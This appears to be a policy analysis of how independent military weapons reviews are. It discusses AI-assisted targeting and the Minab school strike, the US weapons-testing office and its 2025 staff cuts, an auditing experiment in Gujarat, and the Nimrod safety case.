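A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war.

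The chapter weakens the case for leaving targeting software out of weapons reviews. That case relies on a person, with a lawyer available, examining the target before anyone acts. If the software initiates the action and a person only monitors it, there may be no time for legal advice on each target, and more would depend on checking the software beforehand. Software that became an autonomous weapon in this way would also need the separate senior review. However, the chapter describes what might happen in the future, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

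The doctrine itself might need a legal review in another country. Germany's definition of a method of warfare includes a "plan, concept or doctrine" for military operations. The Dutch put doctrine through a separate process that includes the ministry's lawyers. In 2017, US policy did not specifically require a review of doctrine, although lawyers often advised the people writing it. The Joint Staff said the revision came from a process lasting several years, but any legal advice the writers received is not public.

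### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Most of what is known about the findings comes from Bloomberg interviews with unnamed officials, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Many other reports draw on the same interviews, so they provide little independent confirmation.

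The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database used for targeting.

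US forces were also working very fast, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and that Palantir's Maven Smart System reduced much of this work to minutes. Maven combines satellite images and other intelligence for military planners. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

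Palantir denies that this was its job. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes the company as saying it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Palantir also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because software can work as its maker intended while its users rely on it for something else.

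The officials describe a wrong database entry, a rushed process and too much trust in software that didn't correct the entry. It would therefore go too far to say that an AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point, and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said that people kept the final authority over what to attack.

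It is also not publicly established whether Maven had undergone a weapons review, or whether one would have prevented the strike. A review of the Tomahawk wouldn't have helped, since the problem was the choice of target. Reviewers of Maven could have asked what the software did with old intelligence, and a written answer from Palantir might have corrected the staff's mistaken belief. The lawyers could then have advised checking the date of the intelligence for every target. But they couldn't have repaired the database, and commanders trying to hit 1,000 targets in a day might have ignored the advice.

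Officials say a different check was missing. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to attack, but no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The department had ended the wider civilian-harm programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). A team that looked at recent images of the site might well have noticed the playground, whatever the database recorded.

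After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions have already found some anomalies. This is an improvement, but it should also prompt a new legal review. Staff will now have a better reason to trust the software with this check, so someone needs to find out how many bad entries it misses.

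The Pentagon controls access to the evidence about Minab much as it controls access to its weapons reviews. In October its officials planned to withhold the report on the school strike there until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A provision in the House defence bill would require the department to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The department could delay that deadline by not finishing the report, whereas a fixed date would be harder to avoid. Officials involved said the report had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

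### Writing access into the contract

A reviewer who needs a supplier's test data mid-project may find that the department never bought the right to see it. Goussac and Boulanin therefore want states to settle access when they sign the contract. The contract can specify what the supplier must deliver and prove, including its claims about test results. It can also require the supplier to share the documents needed for a thorough legal review, and provide for repeat assessments as the software changes.

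Some of the work has to happen before the department invites bids, when it writes down what it wants the product to do. Goussac and Boulanin warn that safeguards missing at that stage may be difficult to add later. They also recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and testing methods. Companies that know the limits from the start can design for them. For targeting software, the requirements could include a warning whenever the intelligence on a site is more than, say, a year old.

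The United States planned something like this in 2022, when a Defense Department strategy called for standard contract language on independent testing and on monitoring an AI system's performance. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how the department can apply such guidance on its shortened purchasing timelines. In November 2025, Britain's defence ministry began piloting the AI Model Arena, which tests companies' models against the ministry's own benchmarks for reliability and security. The results give officials better evidence than a sales presentation, but a model that does well on a benchmark may still do badly when used over an unfamiliar city.

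Suppliers may resist sharing data that reveals how their products work, and the department may lack people who can interpret it. Goussac and Boulanin recognise both problems. For the second, they suggest that the state keep its own technical experts or hire trusted outside evaluators, either of which would help it check a company's claims. But a state could follow this advice and still certify its own purchases, because experts who are independent of Palantir may work for the department that wants Maven.

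The purchasing department also negotiates the contract, so the reviewers get only the access that the department thinks to ask for. A department in a hurry might give up test data for an earlier delivery date. A standing rule could prevent this by requiring every contract for targeting software to make the supplier send test results and notice of each update directly to the review body. The reviewers would then learn of changes even if the department forgot to tell them.

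## What happened when the United States gave its weapons tester a line to Congress?

Lawyers who review weapons get most of their evidence from the department that wants the weapon. The United States has tried to reduce that dependence for a different check, on whether a weapon works. Under a 1983 law, a senior Pentagon official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational testing, in which a weapon's intended users try it under realistic conditions. The director reports the results to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense.

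Like a weapons-review body, the test office works inside a department that may not like its findings, although its director doesn't decide whether a weapon is lawful. The office also has a much longer public record than weapons-review bodies do.

### Why Congress wanted another tester

Each US service tests its own weapons. Before 1983, the Pentagon official who oversaw those tests worked under the official in charge of developing weapons, and critics complained that the services were grading their own weapons. According to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun with a poor test record, helped to change minds in Congress. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create a new testing office.

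The Pentagon opposed creating the office, arguing that it already supervised testing and that another office would add bureaucracy. It continued to object after Congress voted for the office, and in 1997 it proposed changing the office's practices to save time and money. This led two senators to request a study from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) examined the testing of 13 weapons and found that the office's oversight had made realistic and thorough tests more likely. This is good evidence that the office improved the tests, though better tests help soldiers only if someone acts on the results.

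### From test plan to report

The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger* quotes the statute, which requires the President to choose "solely on the basis of fitness" for the job. The President can also remove the director but must give Congress the reasons, a requirement that has done little to protect other officials. According to PolicyRisk, the director may speak to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary without anyone else's approval, so the officials who buy weapons can't stop a bad result from reaching them. The director only advises on developmental testing, the trials that engineers run while they are still changing the design, and so is less likely to later judge a design they helped to fix.

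Suppose the Army wants a new armoured vehicle. The Army writes a test plan, and operational testing can't begin until the director approves it. The director's staff check whether the trials cover realistic terrain and threats, whether the test vehicles resemble the ones the factory will make, and whether the programme has enough money for the trials. Soldiers and the Army's own testers then carry out the plan, while the director's office monitors the work and evaluates the data for itself.

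Before the Army moves from limited to full-rate production, the director must report to the Secretary and to Congress's defence committees on whether the testing was adequate and whether the vehicle is effective and suitable. Effective means that a unit can do its job with the vehicle, and suitable means mostly that it is reliable and usable. For many weapons, the director also assesses live-fire tests, in which testers shoot at the vehicle to see whether the crew would survive.

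The director also sends Congress an annual report on all this work, and the law requires an unclassified version. According to the amendment notes on CounselStack, Congress amended the statute in 2016 to let the service secretaries, as well as the Secretary of Defense, comment on the report. The services can therefore reply publicly, which seems fair, since the director can embarrass them in public.

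The director can't stop a purchase. Once Congress has the report, the department may put a weapon that failed its tests into full production, and it may already have bought many labelled as limited production. The closest thing the director has to a veto is refusing a test plan, which is rare. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 87 approved test plans. The office refused one test plan and one master plan because there weren't enough resources to check that the simulations matched reality. Like many weapons reviewers, it commonly approved documents with conditions.

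### The Sergeant York, the Bradley and the F-35

The Army wanted the Sergeant York gun to protect its tanks from helicopters and other aircraft. The gun already had problems before the test office existed, and it went through demanding trials in 1985, the year the office got its first director. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. He concluded that it would not improve enough on existing defences to justify the further cost.

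The new office added an assessment that didn't come from the Army, but it doesn't deserve all the credit for ending the purchases. The Army's testers ran the trials, Congress had been pressing for proof that the gun worked, and Soviet helicopters were acquiring missiles that could outrange it. Weinberger made the decision, and a secretary more committed to the gun could have read the same results and kept buying it.

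The test office played an even smaller part in the dispute over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry. James Burton, an Air Force colonel working in the Pentagon, pushed for tests that fired realistic weapons at Bradleys loaded as they would be in combat. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015) credits the results with forcing the Army to rework the vehicle's armour and fire protection. POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a campaigning group that has long defended independent testing, but the redesign is not in doubt. Burton succeeded without the legal powers of the office's director. Few reviewers would be as stubborn, and Congress evidently didn't want to rely on finding another who was. In 1986 it made live-fire testing a legal requirement, which the test office now oversees.

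The F-35 fighter, a more recent case, shows that the report before full-rate production may do little to delay deliveries. The jet's operational testing began in 2018, but the office wanted trials against modern air defences that no test range could reproduce, and the simulator for those trials wasn't ready until 2023. The director's report went to Congress in early 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production that March. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 of the jets.

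The office delayed the formal approval by insisting on the simulator, but most of the delay came from the department's slowness in building it. The department kept buying jets in the meantime. The office had also reported year after year that too few F-35s were ready to fly, which gave Congress a reason to ask questions but didn't oblige anyone to buy fewer.

These programmes are famous and may not be typical of the office's work. From fiscal year 2016 to 2024, it judged 89 of 167 systems (53 per cent) operationally effective and 77 of 159 suitable. It fails roughly half of what it assesses, so it clearly doesn't approve systems automatically. The totals don't show how many of the other systems the department fixed, bought unchanged or abandoned.

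### How much does testing slow weapons down?

Members of Congress have sometimes sided with the Pentagon about delays. Defense Daily's *Gilmore* describes a drive in Congress to examine anyone who could slow down a purchase, starting with the test office. J. Michael Gilmore, then the office's director, replied that operational tests couldn't give up rigour to save time and money.

The best audit evidence, GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), dates from that dispute. GAO asked the services which programmes had had disputes with the office that might have affected cost or schedule. They named 42 of the 454 programmes the office had overseen in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, about 9 per cent. GAO examined a sample of the complaints and found significant effects in only a few. Many of the disputes ended, or seemed likely to end, in the office's favour, ExecutiveGov reported, and some service officials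 said that resolving them had helped them manage a system's requirements.

The services had good reason to name the programmes that the office had held up, so 42 probably isn't far too low as a count of open disputes. It is a worse measure of delay, because it leaves out cases where a programme manager avoids a dispute by adding three months of trials that the director would otherwise have insisted on. GAO's slides, published by NDIA, a defence industry association, mention that withheld approvals and repeated drafts create uncertainty for programmes. The audit is also 11 years old, and a few months' delay matters more for a drone that will be obsolete in two years than for a destroyer.

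Late testing can be slow for reasons that have little to do with the testers' independence. Another GAO review, which Warren's letter cites, found in December 2025 that the department's policies for most weapons spending largely failed to involve testers early. According to the letter, the department had addressed none of the review's 13 recommendations by August 2026. If testers first see a vehicle when the design is finished, any fault they find will be expensive to fix, and they will look like the cause of the delay. The test office wants to combine the manufacturer's trials with its own and collect useful data sooner. That would save time, but the testers would rely more on data from the company selling the weapon.

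### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, no more than one of them a senior executive, and 15 military staff. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He said these got in the way of fielding the best weapons quickly, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The office had to place its senior executives on leave at once and end its use of contract staff within seven days. The Deputy Secretary would review any later request to bring contractors back.

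Sources give different figures for the testing office's size before the reorganisation. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff at 94 people, 82 of them civilians. Warren's letter cites GAO for 126 authorised civilian posts. The breakdown by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89.

| Area of work | Civilian posts, May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
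|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Hegseth was right that the office did some work the statute did not require. A Pentagon directive had given it several extra jobs, such as running a programme that develops tools for predicting a munition's effect on its target. But the cuts also affected work that the law does require. The land warfare area, which oversees tests of the Army's weapons, lost 15 of its 19 posts.

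Hegseth put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, in charge. Quade ran the office for almost ten months without Senate confirmation for the post. The Senate confirmed Amy Henninger as director in December 2025, in a 53–43 vote on dozens of nominees (Breaking Defense, *Senate confirms Coast Guard's new top admiral, other key DoD officials*, 2025). She took office on 23 March 2026.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". Congress then used the annual defence act to require the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job, but the rule is weak because the Secretary judges how much is enough. In a separate spending measure, Congress asked the office to report within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing. The office had not submitted the report by May 2026, according to Military Times'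 *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

On 12 August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions, including who had produced the $300 million estimate. They complained that the department had still not justified the reorganisation. The department had acknowledged a year earlier that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review.

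The 1983 law protected the director's access to the Secretary and to Congress, but it left the Secretary in control of the director's staff. Hegseth could therefore weaken the office by cutting its staff, without having to suppress a report or dismiss anyone over a finding. With fewer people, the office could review fewer weapons, and less thoroughly.

### What has happened to testing since

The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for several years. The staff cuts don't explain all of the fall. Some programmes had finished testing, the department had cancelled others, and the office merged some entries on its list. The office also decided that some programmes no longer needed oversight, and it may have done so more readily because it had only a third of its former staff.

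The action officers, who follow individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well, and pointed to gaps in electronic warfare. They also lost access to test data for about two months because Hegseth's order had stopped the work of the contractor that held it. The officers said these problems made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded shortfalls. GAO didn't identify a weapon for which this had happened, but unrecorded shortfalls are hard to find, and the audit ended only about a year after the cuts.

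The action officers also worried about the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and weapons the department wants within a few years. They feared that the services could use it to avoid operational and live-fire tests. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more. Hegseth has since made speed the "organizing principle" of his wider purchasing reform and said he means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He later made the same case for counter-drone systems, but it depends on someone knowing how imperfect the weapons are.

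In the year to September 2025, the office judged 4 of 11 systems effective and 3 of 13 suitable, so it was still willing to publish bad news under an acting head whom Hegseth had chosen. It rated 62 per cent of the testing it assessed as adequate, much as in earlier years. But the cuts came with only four months of that year left, so many of the tests probably took place when the office still had its full staff. Quade wrote that the office had kept its objectivity and independence, and announced a study of how recent cuts to testing staff across the department had affected its expertise.

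On 30 July 2026 the office removed its links to 25 years of annual reports. The Defense Department told Responsible Statecraft that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*). By the end of August readers needed a department identity card to open the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

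The worry about AI has some basis, since software can now read thousands of pages and connect a radar's weakness in one report with a missile's in another. But the unclassified reports already leave out what the department considers secret, and foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to copy them. POGO has posted its own copies and thinks the removal breaks the laws on publishing such reports. Congress still receives the reports, but its members will find them harder to use if outside experts and journalists can't read the next one and explain what is wrong with a weapon.

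### Who will test the AI?

The cuts came as the department was buying much more AI. The office acknowledges in its annual report that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires people who understand software integration and data analysis. Yet the reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled strategy, policy and emerging technologies. The office hasn't abandoned the subject, though. It built up a cyber unit faster than most of its other areas and completed a report for the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

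The office may also overlook AI software. A programme goes on the oversight list if it is expensive, if Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it, or if it provides a critical capability or significantly changes a weapon. A cheap update to targeting software wouldn't qualify on cost. The director could still add it under the other criteria, but would have to find someone with the time and knowledge to oversee it.

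KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a report for which GAO surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 current AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the product in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring it after deployment. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The answers also came from the people building the products, who may be slower than others to notice problems with them.

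The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would change who tests autonomous weapons. It would create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems (DefenseScoop, *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems*, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, its commander would be the main operational test authority for such systems and could buy equipment for tests and prototypes in contracts of up to $20 million each. Committee staff told Breaking Defense that warfare is changing so fast that the military needs some central control (*SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026).

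Putting the testers near the people who fly the drones should make the trials quicker and perhaps more realistic. But the same commander would be buying prototypes, testing them and trying to get drones into use quickly. Congress could limit this conflict of interest by requiring the director to approve the command's test plans and giving the director enough staff to review them.

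## Does independence change what reviewers report?

The US test office reports shortcomings in about half the weapons it assesses, but we can't tell from its record alone how many of those shortcomings an ordinary Pentagon office would also have reported. Measuring the effect of independence requires comparing independent reviewers with similar reviewers who aren't independent. Weapons reviews don't allow that comparison, so the best evidence comes from Indian factories and a British aircraft that caught fire.

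### What weapons reviews can show

Conditions attached to approvals are a poor measure of a reviewer's independence. The Dutch commission attaches them to nearly every approval, even though the head of the purchasing organisation sits on it. Refusals might be a better measure, but Boulanin and Verbruggen don't report how many weapons the Dutch or Swedish reviewers have refused, and early warnings to Dutch buyers mean that some refusals are never recorded.

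Sweden reviews too few weapons for its refusal rate to show much, even if the Delegation published every decision. At two or three reviews a year, it would complete 20 to 30 in ten years. In that time, a lenient body that refused one weapon in ten would refuse two or three, and a strict one that refused one in five would refuse four to six. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

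Reviewers in different countries also apply different treaties, and secrecy keeps outsiders from comparing their opinions. In 2015 the UK Ministry of Defence held the first international Weapons Review Forum, where 14 states discussed how they conduct reviews. A later forum could ask every delegation to review the same fictional missile, using the same test results, and compare their opinions. That would reveal differences in law and thoroughness without exposing secrets. It wouldn't show how pressure affects reviewers, because no armed forces would be waiting for the missile.

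### An experiment with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Until 2009 each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state's High Court had added safeguards: auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Still, hardly anyone trusted the results, and the pollution regulator thought the audits so inaccurate that its staff gave them little more than a cursory look.

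Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to design a two-year experiment (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). It covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly moved 233 plants to a new audit system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
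| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the readings | The regulator, rarely in any depth | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20 per cent again |
| What the fee depended on | Whatever plant and auditor agreed | Nothing in the first year; accuracy in the second |

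The old fees help explain the bad audits. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors who charged much less were presumably not taking all the measurements.

To check the audits, the researchers sent the engineering colleges unannounced to plants in both groups to measure the same pollutants in the same places. Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely put pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

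In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding more honest people, which suggests that a reviewer's honesty depends a great deal on who can reward or punish the reviewer.

Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

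The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and a defence ministry is very different from a dye works.

### What carries over to military lawyers

A military lawyer is paid a salary, not a fee for each opinion, so no client can threaten to hire someone more lenient. The distortion should therefore be smaller than in Gujarat, but some could remain because a lawyer may still hope for a good posting from an officer who wants the weapon.

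Random assignment is easy to copy but would change little in a small office. The three British reviewers at Shrivenham already decide among themselves who will lead a review, which achieves the main aim of keeping that choice away from the procurement team.

In weapons review, the equivalents of the central fund are keeping the buyer out of reviewers' appraisals and promotions and giving reviewers their own testing budget. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not taking them. A legal office with no money for trials is in a similar position to an underpaid auditor, because it can use someone else's figures for free but may be unable to obtain its own.

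Repeat measurements would work well for checking facts. An outside laboratory could fire another sample of shells and see whether as many explode as the manufacturer claimed. Legal judgments would be harder to check this way, since no instrument can measure whether an injury is excessive for the military advantage. The closest substitute would be to have a second lawyer review a random fifth of the files without seeing the first lawyer's opinion. Britain already requires two signatures on every review, but a colleague who starts from the first lawyer's draft may miss whatever the first lawyer missed.

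Paying reviewers for accuracy is a poor fit for weapons reviews, because nobody can score a legal judgement reliably and a bonus for rejecting weapons would only replace one bias with another. A department could still compare the error rate its reviewers expected from a weapon with the rate troops later recorded, and use the difference to improve the next review.

Another difference is that the regulator in Gujarat could fine or close a plant after an honest report, whereas a general can believe an advisory opinion and buy the weapon anyway. More independence might therefore improve the opinion without changing the purchase.

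Job security alone may also help less than hoped. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonable chance of an audit. The comparison is imperfect, because tenure differs from higher pay and a lawyer's timidity differs from corruption. But a reviewer whom nobody can dismiss and whose work nobody checks could become careless.

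### How the Nimrod passed its safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and met a very hot duct. The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

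Much of the review concerns the aircraft's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a machine is safe for a given use. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's summary of how three organisations approved the safety case.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the risk of fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that they had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how much remained. The ministry's Nimrod project team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as the team's independent adviser, signed it off without reading any of the reports. The project team then assessed the remaining hazards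 itself and classed the fire risk as "tolerable".

The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

QinetiQ was a separate company, which made it formally more independent than a ministry lawyer, but its customer was the project team whose work it was supposed to question. This resembles the old system in Gujarat, where a plant hired the auditor who would report on it. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". He also criticised the project team for failing to appoint a proper Independent Safety Advisor to audit the case.

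Lack of independence does not explain everything that went wrong. Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. An adviser with complete job security could have made the same assumption, and reading BAE's reports took no special courage.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless made independence one of his four principles, alongside leadership, people and simplicity. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) explains that he wanted "thorough independence throughout the regulatory regime", particularly for those who set policy, write the rules, audit and enforce. He found a culture that rewarded people for conforming rather than for asking awkward questions. One former senior officer told him that people had once got ahead in the air force by staying on top of airworthiness,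 but by 2004 they did so by staying on top of the budget.

Haddon-Cave conducted the review on the ministry's premises, with some staff on loan from the ministry and without the legal powers of a public inquiry. He still named the individuals he held responsible. An outside lawyer appointed for a single review can do this more easily than a permanent reviewer, who has to work with the same officials the following year.

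### The regulator that followed

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations and created the Military Aviation Authority on 1 April 2010. Bob Ainsworth, then defence secretary, told FlightGlobal that it would be independent of the people who fly and maintain aircraft. The authority stayed inside the ministry, under a three-star officer who reports to the ministry's most senior civil servant. It writes the safety rules and inspects units, and engineers can contact it without going through their commanders.

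According to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), one of the four rejected recommendations would have let the new regulator decide whether an aircraft may enter service. The service chiefs kept that decision, and the regulator only provides assurance about it. Blackburn, in *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, quotes Ainsworth's statement to Parliament and objects that the reforms left ministers without direct responsibility. For a weapons reviewer, it matters more that the organisation that wants the aircraft still approves it.

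Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to have a protected budget. The government agreed only in principle and made it compete for money in the department's ordinary planning. In 2012 the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* confirmed that commanders recognised the regulator's independence and authority, but also that it had never been fully staffed. The US test office had the same weakness before Hegseth cut it.

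The aviation regulator is now part of the Defence Safety Authority, which regulates safety and environmental protection across the ministry and the armed forces under a charter from the defence secretary. The Authority's reports are the best evidence of how a reviewer behaves after several years inside the ministry but outside the organisations it reviews.

The Defence Safety Authority clearly reports bad news. Its *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2025* (2026) rates safety assurance as "limited", the third of four levels, in five of the eight organisations in its summary, including the Army and the Navy. It rates all eight as limited on environmental protection. During the year, the authority's aviation inspectors halted all crewed flying at one unit and sent formal notices to higher levels demanding better checks. The authority also criticises senior officials, noting that the ministry's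 top safety committee had taken little visible collective action on the authority's previous report.

The authority has found problems faster than the department has fixed them. It began the year with 35 enforcement actions open, added 20, closed 11 and ended with 44. One notice to the organisation that supports ships at sea has been open since 2021. The authority's *DSA annual assurance report April 2022 to March 2023* (2023) named shortages of qualified staff and weak safety governance as its greatest concerns, and the *DSA annual assurance report April 2023 to March 2024* called compliance "broadly static". The latest report again puts staff shortages first.

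Some things have improved. The authority called the Navy's response to criticism of its submarine flotilla "first-class". The number of unfinished recommendations from accident investigations fell from 467 to 394. Two service personnel died in safety-related accidents during the year, slightly fewer than in each of the previous two years, though numbers this small can change by chance.

The Royal Air Force received a "moderate" rating for safety, better than the Army or the Navy. The regulator created after the Nimrod accident may be part of the reason, but there is no comparable air force without such a regulator to test this against, and people in military aviation may already have had stronger safety habits.

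A critic's website, *The Elephant in the room and the case for independence*, argues that the aviation regulator is too close to the officials whose failures it should correct, and that it must leave the ministry. The flying ban and the published criticism are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but they don't show that the regulator would be as firm with a minister over a weapon the government badly wanted. The forces also have a stronger self-interest in safe aircraft than in lawful weapons.

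### The argument for insiders

The best argument for putting reviewers inside the department is that they can influence a weapon while it is still cheap to change. British lawyers review a project when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to a particular weapon, and when the weapon enters service.

Insiders also have easier access to secret information. The British lawyers require the procurement team to disclose relevant documents as soon as they are available, including the results of live firings and computer models, and they list these in footnotes to their advice. If a weapon later goes wrong, an investigator with clearance can see what the lawyer knew. Insiders may also hear things that are never written down. An engineer worried about a failed trial will probably mention it sooner to a trusted colleague than to an inspector who might publish it. The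 reviewers' experience of military operations also helps them judge whether a promised restriction would be followed in battle.

The Nimrod case weakens the argument about access, because access helps only people who intend to examine what they are given. The ministry's project team had BAE's reports and good reason to study them, but still missed that most of the hazards remained open or unclassified.

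The argument about timing is stronger, but it doesn't require reviewers to belong to the buying team. In 2025–26, after sustained contact with one organisation, the aviation regulator gave it a special clearance to test and introduce small drones quickly. The regulator was separate from the drone team but still got involved early. However, it was inside the ministry, so this case doesn't show that a wholly external body could do the same.

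### The argument for separation

The most obvious argument against insiders is that they face career pressure. The Gujarat experiment strongly supports this argument, because the same firms reported differently when the plant no longer hired them. Lawyers may resist pressure better than auditors who depend on the next contract, but the air force officers learned to watch the budget without anyone offering them money.

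Shared goals are harder to remove. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. A lawyer who has spent three years helping a team make its missile lawful may sincerely believe it is lawful. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can improve reporting a lot despite such ties, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant.

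Having different people advise and decide may help, even if they share an employer. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one credit rating agency, in which Griffin and Tang compared the business-oriented team that rated complex debt products with the internal team that monitored them. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This wasn't an experiment, and the teams may have differed in other ways. Still, it supports separating reviewers from buyers, though not necessarily by moving the reviewers out of the department.

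Buyers can also filter the information that reviewers receive, which is a good reason not to trust buyers. But it is a weak argument for making reviewers more independent, since BAE's silence misled both the outside adviser and the ministry's own team.

In *Ajax Vehicles*, an answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Pollard (2025) said that ministers had received assurances about the safety of Britain's new Ajax armoured vehicle before Britain announced that it was ready for operations. In November 2025 the Army stopped an exercise after 33 soldiers who had operated Ajax reported symptoms from noise and vibration. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called this "astounding" and said the ministry had still not resolved the underlying problem (quoted in Beyond the Vote, 2026).

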